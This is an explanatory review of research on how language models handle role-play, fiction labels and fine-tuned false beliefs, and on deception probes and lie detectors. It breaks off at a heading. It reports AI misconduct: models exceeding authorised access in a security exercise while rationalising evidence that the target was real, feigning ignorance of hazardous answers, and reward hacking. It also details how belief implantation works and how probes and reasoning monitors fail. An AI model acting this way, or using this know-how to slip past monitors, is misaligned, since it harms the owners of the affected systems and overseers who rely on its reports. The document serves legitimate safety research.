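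Ablation can change a large model's answers, even though one might expect the model to work around whatever the experimenter removes. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) used questions that a model answered wrongly less than 10% of the time by mistake but more than 90% of the time when it was supposed to lie. Setting the output of 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads to zero reduced lying to about the rate of ordinary mistakes.

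The researchers selected these heads greedily for their effect on lying, whereas Ghosh's directions came from probes that separate true claims from false ones. Removing a head also removes everything else it carries. The contrast suggests that models can have a small set of components for saying false things, and that a truth probe is not a good way to find them. However, lying on instruction differs from playing a scholar who means what he says, and the two may depend on different heads.

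### Knowing a colour and confirming a sentence

The Decoder reports Anthropic's finding that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another to confirm that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true. This suggests a similar separation in factual knowledge. Truth probes are trained on whole statements, so they probably read something closer to the confirming mechanism, while a user who asks what colour a banana is would get an answer from the first mechanism.

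If this is typical, Claude steered along a truth direction might deny that bananas are yellow but still describe a yellow banana in a recipe. A truth probe could then accurately predict what a model will confirm but miss what guides the rest of its writing. The Qwen model in the cup experiments showed a similar split when it reported a changed colour but kept applying a rule to the original one.

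The Decoder's article goes further and says that contradictory answers come from different parts of a model, with nothing central to coordinate them. That may be true of some contradictions, but separate mechanisms don't have to contradict each other. Both of Claude's mechanisms developed from training text in which bananas are nearly always yellow, so they should agree almost every time. A conflict would become likely only if something, such as a role, changed one mechanism but not the other.

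The banana finding can't explain all of Ghosh's results either. It fits the experiments in which the models wrote full sentences, since those might not involve the confirming mechanism. But Ghosh also had the models say whether claims were true. A direction trained on true and false statements should matter most in that task, yet removing the direction still made little difference.

### Three studies of role-play compared

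Ghosh's truth scores followed the persona. Lampinen and colleagues found that scores reversed during a conversation about chakras. Sturgeon and colleagues, by contrast, found that prompting a model to play a historical character barely moved the scores of the character's false beliefs toward those of true statements. At least four differences between the studies could explain the different results.

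| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues | Ghosh |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Position of the score** | The model's "Yes" or "No" | The end of a statement | The generated answer, among others |
| **Claims that moved** | The topic of the conversation, such as chakras | False beliefs of the character's era, relative to other falsehoods | False beliefs common in 1500 |
| **Context** | Three short exchanges or a long conversation | A system prompt or up to 32 examples | An instruction to be the scholar |
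| **Measure** | Gap between the scores of two opposite answers | Distance from the average false statement to the average true one, and change relative to other falsehoods | Shift towards "true" |

The scale of measurement could explain much of the difference between these findings, because the same change can be accurately described in different ways. Suppose the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 10. When the model takes on a role, the score for "yes, light needs an aether" rises from 4 to 5 and the score for "no, it doesn't" falls from 5 to 4. On Sturgeon and colleagues' calibrated scale, the false answer has moved from 0.4 to 0.5, which is still only halfway to true. In Ghosh's terms, it has shifted towards "true". The margin that Lampinen and colleagues use has gone from 1 to −1, a complete reversal.

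Scale may not explain everything, though. Sturgeon and colleagues' system prompt lowered Llama's raw scores for the character's false beliefs, but less than for other falsehoods. Both studies may show the scores for a character's false beliefs rising relative to those for other falsehoods, but if Ghosh's scores rose in absolute terms, the two studies conflict. Settling this would require putting the scores on one scale, which none of the three studies does.

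Researchers have only partly tested whether it matters where in a conversation the score is taken. Sturgeon and colleagues' results changed little when they moved a statement from the user's turn to the model's, but scoring the end of a statement differs from scoring an answer to a question. At "Yes" or "No", the activations may reflect the answer the model has just given or is about to give, as well as the claim itself. An experimenter could test this by replaying the chakras conversation and scoring the same claims at the end of a user's statement.

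The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest about which claims a role affects. Lampinen and colleagues and Sturgeon and colleagues both found that the role mainly affected the claims it had a stake in. But neither group tested the other's claims with its own procedure, so we don't know whether a long conversation with Darwin would reverse the score of the aether claim.

Scores can clearly change without a long context. Opposite day reversed the original probe's scores after a few exchanges, and an instruction to take on the persona was enough in Ghosh's models. In Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments on Llama, 32 biographical examples produced a smaller protection gap than the system prompt did, though the examples often failed to make the model adopt the character. A data repository that appears to belong to their study, *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026),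 has scores for Qwen with 0, 10 and 32 facts in the context, and with a bare "You are [Name]" prompt and a fuller one. Those scores could be used to test whether length matters, but only for contexts made up of facts about the character's life.

Unlike a list of such facts, the chakras conversation includes earlier chatbot turns that state the disputed claims, so agreeing with the claims when asked the test question also keeps the chatbot's answers consistent. A short exchange in which Darwin defends the aether might have this effect even if a long biography did not. None of the three studies separates the effect of context length from the effect of how many times the model has apparently endorsed the claim.

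The choice of model is a less likely explanation. Lampinen and colleagues got their long-conversation results from Gemma, while Sturgeon and colleagues used Llama and Qwen. But Ghosh found that truth scores followed the persona in all three families and in OLMo.

Ghosh's ablations also make the disagreement less puzzling. If most of a persona's effect on answers bypasses the truth directions, scores and answers need not move by similar amounts. Llama could then stay in character as Darwin every time, as it did with Sturgeon and colleagues' system prompt, while the aether claim's truth score stayed well below a true statement's.

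## What models learn from training text labelled as fiction

Ghosh's models still had the instruction to play a scholar of 1500 in their context when they answered. Models are also trained on fiction, but the novel and its title page are no longer in context when a user asks a question. Anything the model retains about either has to be in its weights.

### The same story in the prompt and in training

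Suppose a document opens with a note that its contents are made up, then describes the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. If the document is in the prompt, the model can refer back to the note when someone asks who won.

Training instead adjusts the weights so that each token of the document becomes more likely given the tokens before it. This could make the model more likely to name Sheeran as the winner only after a note of this kind, or in any context. Both changes help the model predict the document, and training on the document does not penalise the second. Both in effect store the claim, but only the first also stores Lewis's prefix ("in the story").

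Models draw different conclusions from the same text when it is in the prompt than when they are fine-tuned on it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash one-sentence descriptions of invented celebrities. For some of them the name always came first, as in a sentence that named Daphne Barrington before describing her as the director of "A Journey Through Time". The model then had to pick the right name given only the description. It was almost always right when all the descriptions were in the prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on them, because it preferred names that had come at the end of other training sentences. The gap was smaller when the facts belonged to a larger body of related knowledge.

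Concluding that a claim is false because it appears in a work of fiction is also an inference, so a model might well make it when the document is in its prompt but fail to when trained on the document.

### Implanting a belief with documents

*Synthetic document fine-tuning* implants a claim by training a finished model on thousands of generated documents that treat the claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. For each claim, they started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. A language model then came up with types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, and ideas for each type, and wrote and revised the documents. They trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens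 long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Slocum and colleagues test whether a model really believes an implanted claim by measuring *belief depth* in three ways. *Generality* is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. *Robustness* is whether the model maintains the claim under scrutiny. Sturgeon and colleagues' challenge test is a mild test of robustness. Slocum and colleagues warned the model that it had just been trained on something false, asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The third measure is whether truth probes score the claim like a true statement.

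They compared this method with prompting, using the best of 20 system prompts that Claude wrote to be as convincing as possible. Prompted and fine-tuned models both used the false claims in their tasks. Under scrutiny, the prompted models often gave the claims up, while the fine-tuned models mostly kept them and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Longer reasoning didn't change this much. In one example, a fine-tuned Qwen model noted that 350°F is common advice but settled on 450°F after thinking about it.

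Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend that a false claim was true. It answered plain questions as if it believed the claim, but did badly when they told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. This is fairly good evidence that the fine-tuned models were not pretending.

Implausible claims were harder to implant. A model trained on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Models were less likely to reject subtler falsehoods, such as the claim Slocum and colleagues used that children dream in black and white. The probability that the original model gave to the false option accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well claims were implanted, on most measures.

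Both prompting and fine-tuning usually made a standard truth probe score the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except when the claim was among the most implausible. The probe therefore couldn't distinguish the method whose effects held up under scrutiny from the one whose effects didn't, so these results are as much evidence of the limits of probes as they are of belief.

Slocum and colleagues did better with stricter probes. They implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in Llama 3.1 8B, then trained probes to separate true from false across these and 20 other subjects, always testing on a subject left out of the training. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every invented event from after the model's knowledge cutoff. One probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent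 some implanted claims a little like suppositions. But that probe also relied on how normal a text seems, and the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the difference it detected may have nothing to do with disbelief.

### Beliefs that pass the tests

A model can reliably repeat a claim it was trained on and still make little use of it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false content and compared them with models trained on matching truthful content. When asked directly, the models trained on false content gave the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a game called Guess the Capital, where factual answers should determine which card a player chooses, training on false content raised the rate of false choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

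That seems to conflict with the high generality that Slocum and colleagues found, but the training material may explain the difference. When they made the documents more varied without changing their number, the model's answers to direct questions hardly changed, but it used the false claim much more in its wider reasoning. A model that has read a false claim in only a few similar forms may learn little more than how to answer questions about it.

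*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns later. Models that learn to *reward hack* (pass a task's tests without doing the task) can become broadly misaligned. Telling them in training prompts that hacking is acceptable prevents this. Jose and Stastny tried to implant the same view in advance by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents.

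The model passed tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues and spoke well of reward hacking. But once it had learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The documents steered later learning when they linked hacking to ethical stances that the model had no reason to connect with it, but not when they had to override an existing association. The implanted view was partly a value judgement, so the result may not apply to purely factual beliefs, such as the right temperature for an oven.

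Training may also affect what the model already knew. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports that training Llama 3 8B on documents with false baking instructions raised the target claim's truth score by 0.38 but barely changed the scores of related claims. The average gap between the scores of unrelated true and false statements shrank from 0.88 to 0.78, and two other implanted falsehoods reduced it to 0.73 and 0.67. However, training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so false content isn't the only kind of training data that narrows the gap.

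### Warnings that training ignores

All of these documents presented the claim as fact. Slocum and colleagues had noticed that a disclaimer at the top of a document did not stop a model from learning the claim. In May 2026, Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues showed the extent of this effect, which they call *negation neglect*.

The researchers made up six claims, including that Ed Sheeran won the Olympic 100 metres and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python. They generated documents that described each claim as true, then added several sentences at the beginning and end warning that the content was false and that nobody should believe it. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on the documents for each claim and asked it 50 questions, some of which challenged the claim. The *belief rate* is the share of questions that the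 model answers as if the claim were true.

| Documents | Where the model met them | Belief rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.5% |
| Unmarked | Training | 92.4% |
| Marked as false | Training | 88.6% |
| Marked as false | Prompt | 15.3% |
| Marked as false, with the true facts added | Training | 39.9% |
| Negation inside the sentence (two claims only) | Training | 0% and 7% |

Training on documents without warnings raised the belief rate by 89.9 percentage points, and training on documents with warnings raised it by 86.1, so the warnings reduced the effect by only about 4%. The model could interpret the warnings, since it mostly rejected the claims when the same documents were in its prompt. Adding a denial immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference in training. GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller Qwen model also showed negation neglect.

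Naming the real winner (Noah Lyles) helped, though least for the more plausible claims. Negation inside the sentence worked, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". This is probably because a warning elsewhere leaves the sentence "Ed Sheeran won" intact for the model to learn, while "did not win" changes the words it learns to predict. But the documents with this negation also differed in other ways, since Mayne and colleagues had written new ones that treated the claim as a myth throughout.

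The remaining 7% came from a claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, is a dentist. The trained model denied this in open conversation but still tended to write "dentist" when asked to fill in a blank. Mayne and colleagues suspected that the many sentences saying Holloway was *not* a dentist had linked his name with the job. When they excluded words related to dentistry from what the model learned to predict, the rate fell to 1.6%.

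Labelling a claim as fiction was no more effective than calling it false at keeping the model from believing it. Mayne and colleagues tested four other qualifiers on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, including describing the claims as fictional and giving them a 3% probability of being true. They put the qualifier either at the beginning and end of each document or around every sentence that mentioned the claim. Training raised the average belief rate from 12.0% to above 97% in every case.

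This result is more worrying than anything in the prompting experiments, because it suggests that models may not keep fiction apart from fact. If a fiction label made models store the claims that follow it separately, they should not have used those claims to answer questions about the real world, but they did. However, the experiment tested the effect of a label rather than of storytelling. A novel about Sheeran the sprinter would differ from a labelled report of his victory in style, plot and much else, and a model might use those differences to recognise the novel as fiction even if it ignored the label.

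### Why training favours the claim

Mayne and colleagues showed that a model can learn the documents without accepting the claim in them, so an inability to do this doesn't explain why it might ignore the warnings. Their experiment had two phases and used the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015.

In the first phase, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on documents full of denials, together with 150 questions about the claim. The answers came from the original model, which had not been trained on any text about the eruption, so they either denied it or didn't mention it. Training on these answers kept the model's responses close to what they had been. In the second phase, the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents alone.

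The extra questions worked in the first phase, and they did not make the documents harder to learn. The model's *loss* is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. On documents the model hadn't seen, the loss fell from 2.00 to 1.12, and training without the questions also brought it to 1.12. Assuming natural logarithms, the geometric mean of p rose from e^(−2.00) = 0.14 to e^(−1.12) = 0.33. So a model can predict the documents equally well whether it rejects the claim or accepts it.

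In the second phase, the belief rate rose quickly, and it rose most for the most plausible claims. Nothing in the documents obviously explains the rise, since the model was already predicting them as well as a model that believed the claims would. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have a bias towards representing such claims as true, but they leave open where the bias comes from.

In a short follow-up experiment not included in the paper, the user's message contained a paragraph describing the claim. The model was trained to write the usual document as its reply, but not to predict that paragraph. It did not come to believe the claim at all, presumably because it could copy the details from the paragraph and had less need to store them in its weights. A bare warning that a document is false doesn't contain the name "Ed Sheeran", so the model still has to learn to produce it.

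### Harry Potter and the San Francisco earthquake

Language models treat Harry Potter as fictional, even though they have trained on many discussions of the plot and a great deal of fan fiction. If training always taught models the content of a story without teaching them that it was fiction, they should describe Hogwarts as a real school that children can apply to.

One reply is that plenty of other text describes Harry Potter as a character in books and films. Such sentences work like "Ed Sheeran did not win", because the model learns to predict the words that mark him as fictional. One of the researchers recalled a test in which half the documents presented a claim as true and half denied it within the sentence. The belief rate for the more far-fetched claims ended up near 0%. That figure is from memory, but it suggests that stories told as if true can't easily outweigh an equal amount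 of text that directly denies them.

Fine-tuning may also differ from pre-training, because it repeats one claim thousands of times in a short period, while pre-training mixes the claim with everything else. In a varied mixture, a model that expects Sheeran as the winner everywhere will do badly on the many reports that Lyles won, so it has to learn when each name is likely. Mayne and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. Varying the size of that set made little difference, but training all of the weights might. These are good reasons to doubt that negation neglect is a general law of how models learn, though it still happens in fine-tuning.

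Retracted scientific papers could be an example from ordinary training data, because a retraction notice often leaves the original text in place below it. In rough early tests by the same group, models sometimes gave a retracted paper's findings when asked about the subject, but reported the retraction when asked about the paper. A model that does this has learned the label but doesn't apply it when answering questions about the subject. The results are hard to interpret, since the model may have trained on copies from before the retraction, as well as on news articles about it.

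Models can also treat a claim as fiction when the training text doesn't label it that way. One of the researchers trained Kimi K2.5 on documents in which a magnitude 9 earthquake destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked about major events in the city that year, the model often recalled the earthquake in its written reasoning and then dismissed it as fictional, such as the plot of the 2015 film *San Andreas*. A search of the documents found no obvious mention of fiction. This is only an anecdote from a run in which the training steps were probably too small, but it fits the finding that implausible claims are hard to implant. Kimi seems to have learned the claim and then rejected it because it conflicted with the rest of its knowledge about San Francisco. Adding explicit denials to the documents never seemed to make such dismissals much more common.

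Plausibility would explain why chatbots don't believe Hogwarts is real, but it doesn't help a model recognise a mundane falsehood. A good test would use a novel that the model has memorised and that falsely credits a real person with an unremarkable achievement, where no other text says the claim is untrue.

### Truthful and untruthful authors

Pre-training text comes without truth labels, so a model that distinguishes truth from fiction must have learned to do it some other way. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that it learns by modelling authors. A newspaper and a health agency cover different subjects, but they may share features such as a formal style. A model can group such authors into a *truthful persona*, infer whether a new text comes from this kind of author, and continue the text accordingly.

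Their main evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Fine-tuning a model called Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions raised the share of truthful answers to other, factually unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. The model couldn't have worked out the answers to the other questions from the ones it was trained on, so training probably changed which kind of author it was imitating. Ordinary trivia questions did not have this effect. But "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and a model could learn to say "no" more often without any idea of truth.

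Joshi and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on arithmetic by several invented authors, some of whom consistently misread the symbols. One author might read a symbol as addition and another as subtraction. The models predicted how an author would treat an unfamiliar symbol only if the training data contained a group of authors who were reliable throughout. Just before the model answered, probes could recover the true answer with 92% to 100% accuracy and the false one with 79% to 96%, whichever kind of author the model was imitating. Control probes for an unrelated answer reached only 24% to 48%. The model seems to have computed both answers and then selected one to suit the author, which is closer to the single-store hypothesis than to a separate set of beliefs for each author.

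Ravfogel and colleagues explain truth directions by the tendency of false statements to occur together, without assuming that authors have a recognisable style. In a collection of news articles, they found that two events from the same article were both labelled as definitely false about twice as often as chance would predict. Llama 3 8B behaved as if it had learned this pattern. The probability it gave to the right ending of a third sentence was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

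On this view, a fiction label may fail because the rest of the document suggests that it is factual. Synthetic documents imitate textbooks and news reports, which are usually reliable, and they are consistent with one another. Slocum and colleagues' results support this only in part. Changing how credible the people and institutions in the documents seemed had little effect, but replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief somewhat on some tests.

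But a model can learn to take a label into account. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a model on definitions that linked made-up aliases to famous people, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition carried one of two random strings as a tag. Definitions with the first tag agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, and definitions with the second contradicted them. When the model later trained on new definitions that had no related questions in the training data, it absorbed more from those with the reliable tag. The effect was small, and noticeable only in models with at least a billion weights.

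The tags got their meaning entirely from the earlier training. Any chatbot can explain what "This is fiction" means, but a model may never have learned to use it to decide what to absorb. Mayne and colleagues suspect that models have seen too few documents with warnings like the ones they used to have learned this. They made a small attempt to teach it, with mixed or negative results.

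## What frame-dependent answers mean for honesty and oversight

A chatbot that says light needs an aether may be lying, role-playing as Darwin, or repeating a claim it learned from documents labelled as false. Because the sentence is the same in each case, we need to know what the chatbot believes and which frame it is speaking in to judge whether it is honest.

### False lines that are not lies

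Lying, in the ordinary sense, means asserting something one believes to be false in order to deceive. An actor playing Darwin neither asserts his lines nor tries to deceive anyone, because he doesn't vouch for them and the audience knows it is watching a play.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that many tests of model honesty overlook this. In one test, the model plays a secret service agent who has hidden a security incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the facility was "100% secure", but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The test would label this reply dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in this situation.

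Researchers who build lie detectors often define lying without requiring an intent to deceive, and their definitions disagree about role-play. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false in that context. By that definition, Darwin's line about the aether is a lie only if the model still rejects the aether while playing him. The benchmark *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) takes a model's belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie, so the line could be a lie even if the model temporarily accepted the aether while playing Darwin. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts any statement that contradicts the default Assistant's beliefs as a lie, in or out of role, because a user sees the same falsehood whatever the reason for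 it.

That last definition is sensible for a safety filter but odd as an account of honesty, since it would treat a historical novel as full of lies. Giving every persona its own beliefs has the opposite problem of letting some deception not count as lying. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Lies* that a model could deceive a user by switching to a persona that doesn't know the truth, even though no persona would be lying.

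### Knowing when the story has ended

A model can play roles honestly if it keeps track of the frame it shares with the user and answers truthfully when she sincerely asks something outside it. If a student interrupts a model playing Darwin to ask whether the aether will be the right answer in tomorrow's exam, her question is outside the role-play, and an honest model would answer it truthfully. Role-play also doesn't excuse misleading a user who never agreed to it. A company can assign its chatbot a character in a system prompt that users don't see, and they may mistake what the character says for what the Assistant would say.

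Smith and colleagues tested whether models would drop a role. After prompts like the secret service one, they told the model it could stop role-playing and asked for its real identity, which it almost always gave. But when a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini say otherwise. Telling it "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have this effect, and neither did assigning it implausible characters. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement had changed Gemini's beliefs about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake.

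That is less puzzling than a changed belief about physics would be, since a system prompt is reasonable evidence about which model is running.

### Reading dishonesty from activations

A lie detector has to compare what a model says with what it believes, or find an internal sign that the two differ. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked for such a sign by training a probe on facts that each appeared twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to lie. Each fact was worded the same way both times, so the probe could learn only from the instruction's effect on the activations. They trained another probe on short scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

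The detector averages the probe's scores over a reply's tokens and flags the reply if the average is above a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose a threshold meant to flag only 1% of ordinary replies, and reported that the detector caught 96% of the lies in a set of role-played deceptions. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole replies. With the threshold set as the paper describes, the detector caught 73.2%.

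Liars' Bench is a harder test. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models, in seven datasets. In some, the model lies on instruction or plays a trading bot that hides insider trading from its boss. In another, fine-tuned models deny knowing the user's gender. Al Zami and colleagues report that probes trained on pairs of instructions had near-chance balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognized as honest) on most of the datasets. A language model that judged the transcripts did best overall, but it could not detect lies that depended on what the speaker knew. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes the same weakness in detectors more generally.

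In the hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed they knew it. For Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A similar probe at the model's middle layer ranked the answers well but still flagged none of the lies, because its threshold came from ordinary conversations and did not work in this new setting.

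The clearest test uses only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Llama gave this reply 78 times as a lie and 112 times honestly, so the wording can't distinguish the two. Al Zami and colleagues first tried a method from Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, which compares a model's activations when it plays deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, with those when it plays honest ones, such as a whistleblower. This method had helped probes transfer between datasets on two small Llama models, but in the larger Llama, the directions it produced did no better than random ones on the identical denials. When they built a direction from new characters who falsely deny knowing things, it flagged nearly every "I do not know", whether it was true or false.

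They did better by measuring knowledge directly. They took questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, and followed each with the same scripted denial. The difference in activations between the two sets gave a *knowledge direction*, which separated true denials from false ones in two of the four models and narrowly in a third. This is closer to the comparison a lie detector needs. But it measures whether the model knows an answer, not whether it believes the answer it gives, so it would be little help with Darwin.

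### Lie detectors under role-play

von Klinski and colleagues tested lie detectors on role-play directly. They had three models play 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They paired each character's false answer with the true answer that the same model gave as the Assistant.

In the first version of the test, each answer follows its own system prompt, so a probe can succeed just by recognising the character's prompt. In the second version, both answers follow the character's prompt. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.5 is chance.

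| Probe trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Scenarios with honest or deceptive characters (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| The same, with more varied facts and orders to answer wrongly (von Klinski) | 0.980 | 0.976 |

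Obedience explains part of the drop. A model told to be a flat-earther disobeys if it answers truthfully about the shape of the Earth. To isolate the effect of obedience, von Klinski and colleagues asked for sums with the answer in square brackets, then scored a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. Seven of the eight earlier probes scored the wrong but obedient answer higher more often than not. The eighth did well on this test, but its scores were reversed on some of the others.

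Their own probe avoids this much as Lampinen and colleagues' refitted one does, by training on questions that come with an instruction to answer wrongly. It still works when the model plays a flat-earther, which is good evidence that the Assistant's view of the Earth remains readable, as the single-store hypothesis predicts. The test isn't perfect, though. The true answers came from the Assistant and often sound like it, with phrases such as "expert consensus", so the probe may rely partly on the voice. The role-plays are also single exchanges, unlike the long conversations that flipped truth scores.

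Fictional characters were the hardest for this probe. The Party member is asked, for example, whether British law permits only one political party. "Yes" is false in Britain but true in the novel. Probes trained on real facts can also separate truths about a story from falsehoods about it. That might explain the difficulty, although von Klinski and colleagues did not test this.

A related problem affects probes for other traits. Researchers usually extract directions for traits such as assertiveness from the default Assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) extracts them under different personas and finds that the representation of the same trait depends on the persona. These differences correspond to differences in how well probes work and how steering changes behaviour. Monitors built on the Assistant may therefore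 work less well as a model moves away from that character, which is when people would most want them to work.

But some representations carry over between personas. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann et al., 2026) reports that a preference direction trained on the Assistant alone also steered the model's choices under six personas. A representation can differ between personas and still share enough for one direction to work on all of them. How much of a truth direction all personas share probably has to be measured separately, since factual belief may not behave like preferences or assertiveness.

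### Levinstein and Herrmann's objections

Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2023 that there was still no lie detector for language models. Besides the failures on negated sentences, they raised a problem that better data may not fix. People have to label a probe's training examples, so they choose statements whose truth is beyond dispute, and the probe may learn whether a statement is widely believed rather than whether it is true. This matters most for questions people don't know the answer to, where a lie detector would be most useful.

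Searching for logical consistency instead of using labels did not solve the problem. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, the probes were highly consistent but only 50% to 57% accurate. The lowest possible score was 50%. A representation that met Herrmann and Levinstein's later uniformity condition would help with both problems.

One reply is to find the properties that confuse a probe and remove them. Researchers added negated sentences to the training data, and von Klinski and colleagues added instructions to answer wrongly. This clearly helps, but only with properties that someone has thought of. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for such properties, yet its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt, so something else must have caused its errors.

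Another reply is to expect less of lie detectors. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a *weak hope*, that detectors can be one auditing tool among several, from a *strong hope*, that they can support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". The weak hope only requires a detector to pick up something that tends to accompany lying.

Their results favour the modest version. They fine-tuned 13 models to hide a behaviour that the models openly discussed in their written reasoning. The balanced accuracy of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models, so the objection still holds against the strong hope. Smith and colleagues add that even if a detector worked, researchers could not yet show it, because they lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. To label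 one, they would first have to establish what the model believed.

### Two errors from one threshold

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector reads truth scores and flags any reply that scores below −1.

| Reply | Truth score | Detector | Better verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Assistant tells a student that light needs no aether. | 3 | Passes it | True and honest |
| In a story the user asked for, a captain says the aether carries the light of his lamp. | −3 | Flags it | Harmless fiction |
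| After a long role-play about chakras, the user says she is really ill and asks if chakra healing can replace her medicine. The model says yes. | 1 | Passes it | False, and she may act on it |

The third reply, which gives dangerous advice, might have scored −3 in a fresh conversation and set off the detector, but the role-play has raised its score to 1. Changing the threshold can't correct both errors. A threshold above 1 would catch the reply but still flag the story, and a threshold of −3 or lower would pass the story but still miss the reply. The detector therefore needs information about the frame as well as the score.

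The third reply may not be a lie. The conversation could have changed what the model believes, or the model could still be playing the mystic because it did not detect that the user had stopped role-playing. A truth score of 1 fits both explanations. The score may also have little to do with how the model produced its answer, because Ghosh found that most of a persona's effect on answers bypasses the truth directions.

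### When the mistake is about the frame

In those examples, the user knows which frame applies, but a model can also be wrong about the frame. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, the exercises were simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

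The models initially had good reason to think that nothing they did was real. But the most serious case, involving Claude Mythos 5, went on for many hours while evidence that the system was real accumulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence, one piece at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such evidence in its written reasoning in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

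In July, Anthropic explained the first three incidents by saying that Claude seemed to believe its targets were part of the simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. When Anthropic replayed part of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the target was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when the text stated outright that it was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

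If Mythos 5 had simply mistaken the frame, better evidence should have changed its actions as well as its words. According to Anthropic, the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and was reckless about possible harm. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, so even a perfect lie detector might never have flagged anything. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning, but they missed this incident because, based on that reasoning, they too judged the environment to be simulated.

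In the Darwin example, the frame is a pretence shared by the user and the model, and the model says something false within it. In the security exercises, "this is a simulation" was a factual claim, and treating it as settled caused the harm.

### Possible remedies

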